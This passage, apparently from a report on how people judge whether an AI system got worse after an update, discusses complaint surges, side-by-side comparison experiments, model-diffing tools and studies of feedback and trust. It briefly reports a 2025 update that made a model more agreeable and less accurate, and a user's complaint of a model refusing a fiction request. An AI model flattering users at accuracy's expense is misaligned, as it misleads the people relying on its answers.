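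Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), that every number in the test set was prime. A model that went from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would appear to have become much less accurate, even if it had never been good at recognising primes. In the terms used for human judges, the test could not distinguish a change in response bias from a change in sensitivity. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and the later version was worse at this task. Neither result shows that it had become worse at the work most users were complaining about.

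#### GPT-6 Astra and Claude in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the same cycle in September 2026. On September 15, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) ("OpenAI sets about fixing GPT-6 Astra's lowered intelligence") that users had praised the model for the first few days and then begun to complain. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be affected most, and many suspected that OpenAI was passing their requests to a cheaper model. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power.

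The evidence for a fault is slight. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI. It treats a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app as the start of a repair because some users said that it helped a little. But companies update apps often, and some users would report an improvement after any update. The article also recommends a web page that is supposed to identify the model behind an answer. Users ask Astra for random numbers and paste the reply into the page, which checks it for patterns that differ between models. This is better than comparing impressions, because the numbers could reveal a switch to a cheaper model whatever users think of the answers. Without known error rates for the page, though, a positive result proves little. The complaints have been neither confirmed nor disproved.

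In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), the journalist Grush complained that Claude had become quicker to refuse requests and to lecture. Claude Sonnet 5 had refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. When Grush tried the same prompts in a new conversation, the model wrote the scenario without objection, so a single refusal may be due to chance. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety rules across several models, but had no confirmation. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of the 168 votes were for Claude being far too preachy and 39% were for having no problems. People who open an article with that headline are not a random sample of Claude's users.

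### Where false alarms come from

Chance alone will produce a steady supply of complaints. Suppose an assistant always fails on 10% of requests, and a million people each send it 20 requests a week. The average user will see two failures a week, but in any given week about 43,000 people will see five or more by chance, and the assistant will seem much worse to them. People who had an ordinary week have no reason to post, so forum readers mainly see posts from the unlucky ones.

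People also give a system harder work as they come to trust it. OpenAI found that Codex users were connecting it to more outside tools over time. OpenAI recommends simple set-ups and short conversations because these did better in its tests. A programmer who moves from small repairs to building a whole application may see the success rate fall even though the system hasn't been updated. The results really have got worse, but the programmer would be mistaken to blame the system.

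Novelty probably plays a part too. In the first days with a new model, people tend to notice what it can do that the old one couldn't. Later they take those abilities for granted and notice the remaining faults more. Welinder's hypothesis is a version of this idea, and it fits the harsher votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found for unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. But those voters were comparing unnamed models, so their votes are only indirect evidence of how people feel after a month with a product they know.

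Hearing others complain may be the most awkward cause of complaints, because it makes their number weaker evidence. A thousand independent reports would be strong evidence, but if one popular post prompts 999 readers to look back at their last bad answer and blame an update, the total contains little more information than the first post did. It is unclear how strong this effect is for AI systems. It seems likely to be strongest around a launch, when many people are already discussing the same model. Real faults are also more likely then, so the timing of a surge does not show whether users are reacting to a fault or to each other.

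### What a surge of complaints is worth

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the time if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that 10% of weeks contain a real regression, and that complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 30% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they describe a crowd with real ability to detect change, with a d′ of about 1.4. Over 100 weeks, the results would be:

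| | Complaints surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a real regression | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Weeks without one | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 surges, 8 coincide with a real regression, which is 23%. In symbols, with R for a regression and S for a surge,

P(R | S) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23

The surge in complaints is still informative, since it raises the chance of a regression from 10% to 23%, while a week without one lowers it to 3%. A 23% chance is enough reason for a company with millions of users to investigate, but a single user deciding whether to abandon a tool should want more evidence.

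The answer depends heavily on the first number, the chance of a regression that week. If a company has just changed several things at once and that chance is 40%, the same surge reflects a real regression 64% of the time. In Claude Code's case, at least one of the three faults was active on about 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20, 2026, so anyone who complained then was likely to be right that something was wrong, whether or not they could tell a good week from a bad one. A well-known case in which complaints were right is therefore weak evidence of how well surges in complaints detect regressions. Measuring that would require counting the surges in periods when the system had not changed, and no such count seems to exist. Companies have little reason to write a postmortem about a week in which nothing went wrong, and some apparent false alarms may be faults that nobody found.

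Better reports would help more than a larger number of them. People write "It feels dumber" even about systems that are working properly, so it only slightly raises the odds that something is wrong. A properly working system is very unlikely to put Korean text in the middle of an English answer. After OpenAI's engineers found the bug that caused this, they could match such reports to it, although it affected fewer than one session in 400. Suppose the company in the invented example counted only complaints that included an example its engineers could reproduce, and that these surged in 60% of the bad weeks and 5% of the others. The company would miss more regressions, but 57% of the surges would coincide with a regression.

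Even a careful count of complaints will miss some regressions. An update that makes answers more agreeable and less accurate, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025, may please many of the people it harms. Complaint counts can also miss regressions in work that nobody watches. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may not show in an automated process until three tasks later. By then, the person who finds the error may have no reason to suspect an update.

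## Comparing the old and new versions side by side

People who complain that a system has got worse are usually comparing today's answers with their memory of earlier ones. A user who can still run the old version can instead give both versions the same task and compare the results. Their verdict still depends heavily on which tasks they try.

Solomon and colleagues tested this in a gridworld experiment. They varied which case people saw after an update and measured how often people then chose correctly between the old and new versions.

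### The gridworld experiment

The system in the experiment was a simple game-playing agent. It moved around a board of squares, called a gridworld, that held coloured balls, patches of lava and a goal. At each step it could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball. The game ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 70 steps. All participants learned the same scoring rule:

| Event | Points |
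|---|---|
| Collecting a blue ball | +4 |
| Collecting a green ball | +2 |
| Collecting a red ball | -2 |
| Entering lava | -3 |
| Each step | -0.1 |

Under this rule, an agent that enters lava once to save ten steps ends up two points worse off.

The researchers had trained six versions of the agent in advance, each with a different set of points, such as a heavy or a light penalty for lava. As a result, each version followed its own policy, which is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. An "update" in this experiment meant switching from one of these policies to another.

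Each participant went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the current policy play a game.
2. They went back through the game and, wherever they disagreed with a move, entered the move they would have preferred.
3. The software looked at the ready-made policies closest to the current one and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections.
4. In three of the four groups, the participant watched the old and new policies play side by side.
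5. Participants in those three groups then either adopted the new policy or kept the old one.

In symbols, the software picked the policy π with the highest value of

Agree(π) = Σ 1[π(s) = a]

where the sum runs over all the participant's corrections so far, *s* is the situation in which the participant made a correction, and *a* is the move they preferred. The term 1[π(s) = a] is 1 if the policy would make that move and 0 if it would not. Moves that the participant was happy with do not enter the sum. A policy that fixes three bad moves and spoils ten good ones therefore beats a policy that fixes two and spoils none, so sensible corrections could still lead to a worse agent.

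The four groups differed in what they saw after each update:

- **Notice only** (69 people). A message announced the update, and the software adopted it automatically.
- **Same board** (62 people). Both policies played on the board that the participant had just corrected.
- **Random board** (76 people). Both policies played on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Salient contrast** (73 people). Both policies played on the board where their scores differed most.

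These 280 people remained after the researchers excluded 28 others for failing an attention check or giving no relevant corrections. Before each comparison, the researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse.

### Which comparison helped

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the participant picked the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards. By this measure the salient-contrast group did best, and its advantage was largest when the update was harmful. People who saw the same board chose correctly on 42.0% of harmful updates, and people who saw the salient contrast did so on 72.7%. (The researchers put every update that failed to raise the average in the harmful category, so it may include a few that made no difference.)

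The salient-contrast group had fewer false alarms and also did slightly better on helpful updates, so these people had not simply become more suspicious of every update.

The groups ranked differently when the researchers scored choices only on the board the participant had corrected. On helpful updates, the same-board group chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. But even on that board, the same-board group's overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the notice-only group, whose software accepted every update (p = 0.088). Most updates improved the corrected board, so accepting all of them gave a good score.

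A same-board comparison misleads people because it can show a real improvement that does not carry over to other boards. In the notice-only group, 35 updates in 100 failed to help overall, but at least 9 of those 35 did help on the corrected board. With updates like these, people in the same-board group could see correctly what had happened on that board and still reach the wrong conclusion about the update. A wish to believe in their own corrections may have added to the error.

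To see what the difference means in practice, suppose that an agent receives 100 updates and that 35 are harmful, as in the notice-only group:

| What the user sees | Harmful updates accepted | Harmful updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only, automatic adoption | 35 | 0 |
| Same board | 20 | 15 |
| Salient contrast | 10 | 25 |

A user who replayed the corrected case would end up with about 20 harmful updates, and one who replayed the most revealing case would end up with about 10. Ten is much better but still a lot, given that these users had a clear scoring rule and had just watched both versions play.

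The random board also helped less than salient contrast. A randomly chosen case is the fairest sample of the agent's work, but one case contains little information. Two policies with quite different average performance may play almost identically on a board where, for example, no lava lies near the balls.

### Final agents, delegation and satisfaction

After five rounds of choices, the final policies averaged 9.77 points across the 18 boards in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is worth a little less than one green ball per game. Solomon and colleagues say that salient contrast beat the same-board group here too, but they report significant differences only from the random-board and notice-only groups.

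At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, though only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. Whether choosing the agent was a good decision depended on how well it played, so the rate alone doesn't show that trust was well calibrated. Within the salient-contrast group, however, people who chose the agent had better agents than people who did not, which is better evidence of calibration. The other groups showed no such pattern.

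People were not more satisfied with demonstrations that helped them judge more accurately. The average rating was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for the random board, and these differences could be due to chance. The same-board group gave significantly higher ratings than the salient-contrast group (5.06 against 4.55) when asked whether the demonstrations showed how feedback had changed the agent, which is reasonable because the same board does show what a correction did. A company that relied on user ratings would have had no reason to choose salient contrast, even though it halved the number of harmful updates people accepted.

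### How strong the evidence is

The published statistics treat repeated choices by the same person as if they came from different people. Solomon and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first does better, with ties counting as half. This count, U, cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. With groups of 73 and 62 people, the limit is 4,526, but the U for their main comparison is 24,771, so the test must have compared choices instead of people.

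The result for harmful updates probably survives this problem. Its U of 3,472 exactly matches 56 correct choices out of 77 in the salient-contrast group and 29 out of 69 in the same-board group. Those counts would mean about one harmful update per person, so repeated choices by the same person cannot have distorted the result much. The gap is 31 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 if all the choices were independent. Even if they carried only half as much information as independent ones, the margin would be about 22 points, and the gap would still be clearly above zero. The same-board group's overall advantage on the corrected board is less secure, since its p-value was 0.04 even before allowing for repeated choices.

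After the first round, the groups also judged somewhat different updates, because accepting or rejecting a policy determined which one the participant corrected next and so which update the software offered. Some of the difference between groups could come from harder or easier comparisons, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

The researchers also gave participants a goal with a fixed scoring rule, so every choice had a right answer. Someone choosing between two versions of a writing assistant has to work out what they want as well as which version delivers it, and may change their mind after seeing the results. The experiment measures how well people judge an update when their goal is settled, which is probably the easier case.

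#### The trouble with the most revealing case

A more basic limitation is that the software needs both policies' scores on every board to find the one on which they differ most. A developer with those scores could calculate both averages and tell users which version is better. A demonstration would still help people see how the versions differ and decide whether they agree with the scoring. But users and developers can't use the method as it stands without a reliable score, which they often lack for open-ended work.

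The case where the two versions differ most can also mislead users about which version is better. The shop owner's two email assistants differ most on refund requests, where the new version is much better, so a salient-contrast display would show the refund request. The owner would then accept an update that makes replies worse on average. In this example, replaying the corrected case would show the same email.

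Salient contrast works well only if the version that wins by the widest margin is usually also better on average. This seems to have been true for the six policies and small set of boards tested. But salient contrast would mislead users about an update that helps a lot in one place and does a little harm in many others. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining it with the same board, but this would not have helped the shop owner. Showing the largest gain and the largest loss would at least have warned the owner that the update made some results worse, though not how often.

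### Finding disagreements without a score

Software can look for revealing cases without knowing which version is better, by looking for places where the two versions act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, built such a method for game-playing agents, and Solomon and colleagues drew on it. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At each step the software asks the other agent what it would have done.
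2. When the two disagree, the other agent plays on from that point for a few steps, and the software records where each agent ends up.
3. The software scores the importance of the disagreement as |V(leader's last position) - V(other agent's last position)|, where V is the sum of the two agents' own estimates of how good a position is, put on a common scale.
4. The other agent returns to the point of disagreement, and the game continues. The software later repeats the process with the roles reversed.
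5. The most important disagreements, minus any that overlap too much, become a set of five short clips.

Looking a few steps ahead filters out disagreements that don't matter. If one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the disagreement's importance is close to zero.

In the first of two studies, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and picked the better player in three pairs. One group saw the two agents' disagreements on one screen, while the other saw the usual alternative, a separate video of each agent's most important moments. For all three pairs, people who saw the disagreements were right significantly more often. One pair resembled an update because the expert agent had the same set-up as the mid-range agent but twice as much training. The expert averaged 110,000 points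 and the mid-range agent 50,000, yet people who watched separate videos struggled to tell which was better.

Their comments suggest why. One of them found the expert "very indecisive", an impression Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. They couldn't see what the weaker agent would have done in the same spot, so the clip counted against the better player.

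The second study was less favourable. It asked 45 people which of two simulated drivers cared more about a trait such as speed or keeping its distance. The disagreement clips led to significantly better answers for one pair of drivers, mostly because the separate videos of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The disagreement clips seemed to do worse on another question, because one driver happened to have an empty lane in those clips and sped ahead. With only five clips, accidents like these can decide the answer. Neither study found a significant difference in people's confidence or satisfaction, and nor did the later gridworld experiment.

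These studies changed both the choice of moments and whether the agents appeared together at once. The gridworld experiment separates the two, because its same-board, random-board and salient-contrast groups all watched the two policies side by side. Accuracy still differed between those groups, so the choice of moments matters even when users see both versions together.

The method also depends on the agents' own estimates, which may be wrong. If an update used a faulty training signal, the new version may overrate the situations that signal trained it to seek. Its estimates would then distort the choice of clips.

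#### Describing only what changed

Companies often describe an update by listing what changed, as release notes do. This saves space but requires readers to know the old version well. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested the effect of that requirement in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants first memorised a simple rule for moving through a maze. They then used decision trees, which are diagrams of yes-or-no questions, to predict an agent's next move. Some trees described the agent's behaviour completely. Others gave a move only where the agent departed from the memorised rule, and marked all other cases as following the rule.

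When a complete tree was no larger than the tree of differences, people generally responded faster or found the task easier with the complete tree. When the tree of differences was much smaller, they did about equally well with either. Applying the memorised rule took extra effort, but forgetting it was not the main problem, since nearly all participants could still recall it halfway through.

Participants in the study predicted an agent's behaviour rather than choosing the better of two versions, and they did not see the two policies in action, so the findings do not conflict with the gridworld results. The study does suggest that a list of changes is a poor substitute for showing both versions, particularly because chatbot users know the old version much less precisely than these participants knew their one-line rule.

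### Comparing versions of a language model

Two game-playing agents that follow fixed rules act differently only where their rules differ. Side-by-side comparison is harder with language models, whose answers vary even when the version stays the same. One of 13 researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) said that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find a chatbot's rare behaviors.

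Reading several answers from each version does not reliably show users how the versions differ. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to describe any general differences between two groups of ten short texts, and analysed the answers of 47. In one task the texts described a doctor, who tended to be a man in one group and a woman in the other. Fewer than 60% of the people working unaided noticed. In the other task the texts described a harvest, and the researchers had edited them so that the crops were the only systematic difference. 25% of people noticed the difference in crops, while 54% reported differences that did not exist, such as more machinery or more talk of hard work in one group.

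The two groups of texts represented different prompts rather than different versions of a model, but comparing them requires the same kind of judgment. As in the face-search experiment, people treated ordinary variation as a real difference.

#### Software that points out the differences

Hedderich and colleagues tested a tool called Spotlight as a remedy. It collects many answers from each side and searches for words, or sets of words, that appear systematically more often on one side. People who saw the relevant words next to the harvest texts ("maize, beans", more often in group 1) found the true difference significantly more often, and in less time. But the share who reported false differences fell only from 54% to 43%. Knowing a real difference evidently did not stop many people from seeing false ones, though the researchers point out that they had not told participants that the words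 covered every real difference.

This was a favourable test for the tool, because each person saw only the words for the difference they were supposed to find. Someone who runs Spotlight on a real update gets a long list and has to decide which entries matter. The researchers' own comparisons of older models, with 500 stories from each version, show what such a list contains:

| Change of model | What the stories contained | Old version | New version |
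|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini | Dr. Li eats oatmeal for breakfast | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini | Dr. Li makes a "positive impact" | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini | The Kenyan farmer's name is Juma | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | Dr. Li is a woman | 44% | 79% |

Someone who read only one story from each version would probably not have noticed any of these changes. A person who wants varied stories would count the repeated name as a regression, while someone who needs a single story might not care. The tool can show that a change occurred, but users have to judge whether it is an improvement.

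Other software describes differences in sentences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one stable and one a preview. One method used a language model to describe how the answers differed, and another searched for features that an auxiliary network had extracted from the text. Both found differences that Google had not documented. The preview used more structured formatting, and a manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model described the tables as a way to organise information, while the feature search reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens. The first description would be much easier for a user to act on. Neither method uses correctness scores, so a user cannot learn from them whether the answers in the tables are right.

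#### How to lay out the answers

When someone has many answers from each version, the layout affects what they notice. Reif and colleagues built a tool, GROVE, that merges answers into a single diagram in which shared wording appears once and paths branch where the answers differ. In three online studies, they compared GROVE with a plain scrolling list.

In one study, people judged which of two sets of answers was more varied. The researchers had produced the sets with slightly different amounts of randomness. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher when people saw the answers in a diagram rather than a list. In another study, 40 people looked at 20 answers to each of two hidden prompts and answered specific questions, such as which prompt's answers mentioned a name more often or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. Accuracy was 10 points higher with the list, and about 6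 points higher with the list when people answered detailed questions about a single set of answers.

People's opinions again did not match their accuracy. In all three studies, they tended to say that the diagram helped them better understand the range of answers, even in the two where they made more mistakes with it. In practice, users should look at a summary to check whether a new version has become repetitive, and read the answers to check whether it has started to get names wrong.

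Reading has limits too, because some differences are invisible. *Lexara* (2026) presents a toolkit for testing chatbots that draw charts from data. Its users liked seeing the expected and actual charts side by side, but one found two charts that looked identical and did not score as identical. Comparing the charts' code line by line showed a difference in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a reader points at part of a chart. The toolkit also gave some empty charts high scores, so its scores could mislead as well.

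Developers have many tools for comparing versions, but most only show the outputs. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, a 2025 survey of tools for prompt developers, found many that place the outputs of two prompt versions side by side. None of these supported comparing two versions to find the cause of a fault.

#### Reports that give a verdict

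A tool can also run the comparison itself and report only what went wrong. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) does this for text classifiers, models that sort text into categories. It makes a small change to each test sentence that should not affect the answer, such as adding spaces or changing capital letters. It then checks whether the new version changes its answer more often than the old one, using only sentences that both versions originally got right.

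In one comparison, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But it also lowered the share of answers that stayed the same when the text had extra spaces, from 69% to 45%. A user who tried a few clean sentences would have seen only the improvement, but one working with text from badly scanned documents might have found the new version less dependable.

Hossain and colleagues gave a report on another update to eight engineers and researchers. Seven correctly identified the failed check that should block the release. This shows that people with technical backgrounds can read such a report, but not that the report improves their judgment, because the study had no comparison group and the report already marked the failure as blocking. The tool also requires someone to decide in advance which changes should leave an answer unaffected. That is easy for extra spaces but much harder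 for the tone of an email.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) proposes "update cards" for people who are not engineers. These short notices list changes in a system's performance, training data, limitations and biases. A card could warn a user about failures that no single example would reveal. The paper also notes that cards don't explain a system's reasoning on a particular case, give busy people more to read, and become impractical if a system changes every other day. At its fastest pace of updates, Cursor would need almost five cards a day for Composer.

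## Judging a system you have corrected

Many people who judge an update helped produce it by marking answers as wrong, rewriting bad paragraphs or explaining what they wanted. This could bias them in either direction. They may look for signs that their effort worked, or they may remember the old mistakes more clearly because they corrected them. Everyone in the gridworld experiment corrected the agent, so the experiment cannot show how correcting affects judgment. That would require a comparison group that saw the same results without correcting the agent.

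### Repairing a face detector

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) made such a comparison with 153 online workers. Participants looked at three rounds of 30 photos in which software had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had prepared the results by hand so they could control how many mistakes each person saw. The mistakes were boxes around things other than faces and faces left without a box.

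About half of the participants only said whether each result was right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. The others also repaired the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The instructions told them that the model would learn from their repairs between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this more believable. In reality the repairs had no effect, because the researchers had fixed the accuracy of each round in advance:

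| Version of the experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Constant accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Falling accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 photos, so the versions differed only in when the mistakes appeared.

People who repaired the system's mistakes gave lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less than people who made no repairs, whether its accuracy then rose or fell. The published test statistic implies a gap in trust of about 0.45 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each group, the person who had made repairs would trust the system less about 62% of the time. The researchers had expected people who made repairs to trust the system more if it then improved and less if it did not. Similarly, studies of human teams had found that people trusted a leader more if the leader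 took their input seriously and less if the leader ignored it.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to repair them. Users had to spend time and effort on a wrong result but only glance at a correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that each repaired mistake counts twice in a person's memory. A system that is right 80% of the time will then seem to be right 67% of the time (80 / (80 + 2 × 20)).

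If this is what happens, the effect on judging an update depends on whether the user keeps making repairs. Someone who repairs the mistakes of both versions will underrate both, but may still compare them fairly. But someone who repaired the old version's mistakes for a month and then only reads the new version's answers would be comparing 67% with 80%, and would see an improvement even if the system had not changed. The experiment did not test this case, since nobody switched from repairing to reading.

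The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that people found the repairs a nuisance. Only the people who made repairs had to sit through the pauses and expected the model to learn, so some of their low trust could also have come from waiting or from disappointment with the model's progress.

### Why a decline was harder to see than an improvement

After the last round, participants rated on a five-point scale how much the system had changed. They noticed whether accuracy had risen or fallen, and making repairs had no significant effect on their ratings. But they distinguished a rise from no change much better than a fall from no change. In the table, d is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations, the same unit as the d′ used for detecting a change.

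| Groups compared | d |
|---|---|
| Rising and constant accuracy | 1.37 |
| Constant and falling accuracy | 0.50 |
| Rising and falling accuracy | 1.95 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, you could use one person's rating to guess whether their system had improved or stayed the same and be right about 75% of the time. You would be right only about 60% of the time when guessing whether it had got worse or stayed the same.

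The rise and the fall were equally large, at 20 percentage points. Without bias, the constant group's ratings should have been about halfway between those of the other two groups, but they were much closer to those of people who had seen a decline. An unchanged system seems to have looked slightly worse to people by the end, which made a real decline harder to distinguish from no change. Some ratings may also have been close together because they were near the bottom of the five-point scale. Users like these would recognise a good update fairly well but would often confuse a bad update with no update.

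People also misjudged what their repairs had achieved, crediting them with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Those who made repairs agreed more with the statement "The system correctly uses the information I enter" when accuracy had risen than when it had stayed the same (d = 0.73), although the system had not used their input in either case. Agreement among those who saw accuracy fall did not differ significantly from that in either of the other groups.

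The direction of change had no significant effect on trust. By the last round, one group's system was right 90% of the time and another's was right 70% of the time, but the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. Similar trust is reasonable if people were judging the whole session, because everyone saw 18 mistakes, but a judgment of the whole session would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use the current version.

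### The experiment with accuracy held constant

Six years later, the same researchers published three further experiments in which accuracy was always 80% (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*). They first tried to find out whether the repairs themselves or the belief that the model was learning had lowered people's opinions.

The new experiment used the face-detection task again, with 107 people in four groups. Some participants only marked results as right or wrong, while others also made repairs. In each case, some believed the model was updating between rounds and others did not. Two of the groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the new one is partly a reanalysis of old data.

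The belief made no significant difference to estimated accuracy, perceived change or trust. This suggests that the promise of learning did not cause the 2020 result, although the promise may not have been very convincing. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, participants who had received the promise averaged 4.71 out of 7, only a little above neutral.

The effect of making repairs was less consistent:

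| Measure | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower among people who made repairs | No significant difference |
| Perceived change | No significant difference | More decline among people who made repairs |
| Trust | Lower among people who made repairs | No significant difference |

The two experiments found significant effects on different measures. But according to the abstract of the 2026 paper, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, which is true only of the earlier experiment. In the new one, the test statistic (F) had to reach about 3.93 to be significant. It was 3.71 for estimated accuracy and 3.95 for perceived change, so only the second result was significant, but both were so close to the threshold that there is little reason to treat them differently.

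The missing effect on trust does not prove that the 2020 finding was wrong, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect of that size more than a third of the time. Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that repairing obvious mistakes lowers people's opinion of a system, but leave it unclear whether it also makes them think the system is getting worse.

The clearer result was that participants as a whole gave significantly lower estimates of accuracy after the third round than after the first, although accuracy had not changed. This agrees with the 2020 ratings, in which an unchanged system seemed to have become slightly worse. Estimates may have fallen because participants got bored or because they remembered more mistakes as the rounds went on. Every participant at least marked each result, so the experiment did not test whether people who only looked at the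 photos would also have lowered their estimates.

#### An improvement that had not happened

The other two experiments used text. Participants read short passages from history and computer science textbooks, along with a simple program's guess at the subject and the five words that had most influenced the guess. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the program so that it took "hardware", for example, as a sign of history. There were three rounds of 15 passages, and three kinds of participant:

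- Some gave no corrections and believed that they were checking quality for the researchers.
- Some corrected the program's guess and rated how relevant its five words were.
- Some did all this and also picked their own five most relevant words.

The people who gave corrections believed that the program was learning from them between rounds. It was not.

Among 144 online workers, estimates of the program's accuracy rose with every round. They rose in all three groups, including the one that had corrected nothing, and the kind of feedback made no significant difference to estimated accuracy or trust. Everyone had seen the passages in the same order, so the later ones may simply have made the program look better. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 94 computer science students and varied the order of the rounds. Estimates were again higher after the third round than after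 the first in every group.

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the order did not cause the apparent improvement, but it may have caused part of it. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates in the first text experiment and about 5% in the second, where the order varied. Students may also differ from online workers, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the order.

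It is also uncertain whether people thought the program had improved. In the face-detection task, participants estimated how accurate the system had been in the round they had just finished. In the text task, they estimated how likely the program was, in general, to classify a passage correctly. A higher estimate in the third round could mean that participants thought the program had improved, or that they thought they had underestimated it at first. The statistical tests compare the rounds with one another, not with the true figure of 80%, so they can't show whether people's estimates became more or less accurate.

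### Whether subjectivity explains the difference

The researchers attribute the contrast between faces and text to how people experience the two kinds of correction. A face is either in the photo or not, so correcting a box means fixing a faulty system's mistake. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system your own way of thinking. Earlier research gives this idea some support. In a study that Honeycutt and colleagues cite, people who could adjust the settings of a program that recommended papers found the same recommendations more relevant.

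The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not test this explanation directly. They compared two tasks that differed in many ways besides subjectivity, rather than varying subjectivity within one task. The text task showed people some of the reasons for the program's output, while the other task showed a box around a face, which explains very little. The text task also had rounds half as long, and people answered a different question about accuracy.

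The results also fit the explanation poorly. People's estimates rose even when they gave no corrections and did not expect the program to learn, so the rise cannot have required a feeling of shaping it. Only the choice of words was partly a matter of opinion. What people were estimating was objective, since each passage came from one of two textbooks and the researchers had avoided ambiguous passages.

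Explanations seem at least as likely to be responsible. Someone who sees why a program made a mistake may find the mistake understandable, and Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants grew more accepting of the program's reasoning. In the experiment with students, participants also rated the program's words as more relevant in the third round than in the first, although the words had not improved.

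A better test would keep the passages, the program and the explanations the same and change only the instructions. One group could mark every date in a passage, a task with a right answer, while another marked the words that seemed most important. If only the first group became more critical, the subjectivity of the task would be a good explanation. Each condition would also need a group that gave no feedback, and the experiment would need a question about the latest round alone.

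In all three experiments, people's estimates of a system that had not changed drifted in less than half an hour. The direction of the drift depended on the task, so whichever explanation is right, someone judging an update can't correct for the drift by always being a little more generous or a little more sceptical.

### Edits, comments and explanations

Most people now correct AI systems by writing to a chatbot, which is quite different from redrawing boxes. Such a correction usually affects only the current conversation, so it is not a full update, but the user still has to judge whether the new answer is better than the one they complained about.

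The form of a correction affects how much the answer really improves. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat corrections with direct edits. In a direct edit, the user changes the faulty passage in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there. The tests were automated, with software that had access to the right answers standing in for the user. On a set of very hard science questions, the share that one small model solved rose from 6% to 53% with repeated direct edits and to 27% with repeated chat corrections.

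The researchers then asked 15 people, each of whom had written at least one scientific paper, to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. These experts rated direct edits higher than chat corrections on every question, including satisfaction with the final summary, and found direct editing much less tiring. They gave the highest ratings when they could use both methods. They commonly reorganised a summary through chat and then polished the details by hand.

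Direct edits could well make judgment easier. After a chat correction, the model rewrites the whole answer, and the user must reread it all to check for other changes. Participants complained that the model altered parts they had not mentioned and undid changes they had already accepted. After a direct edit, only the text that follows it should be new. But the researchers did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so it is unclear whether the satisfied experts had better ones. The experts also knew which method they were using and did more of the writing themselves when they edited directly, and either could have affected how satisfied they were.

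Impressions and measurements may differ here. The experts thought direct edits better preserved content that was already correct. In automatic tests on logic puzzles, however, the advantages Choi and colleagues describe were in following corrections and working out what else had to change. Chat corrections already preserved more than 90% of the correct entries. Puzzles and summaries are different enough that both findings could be right.

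#### Better feedback without better results

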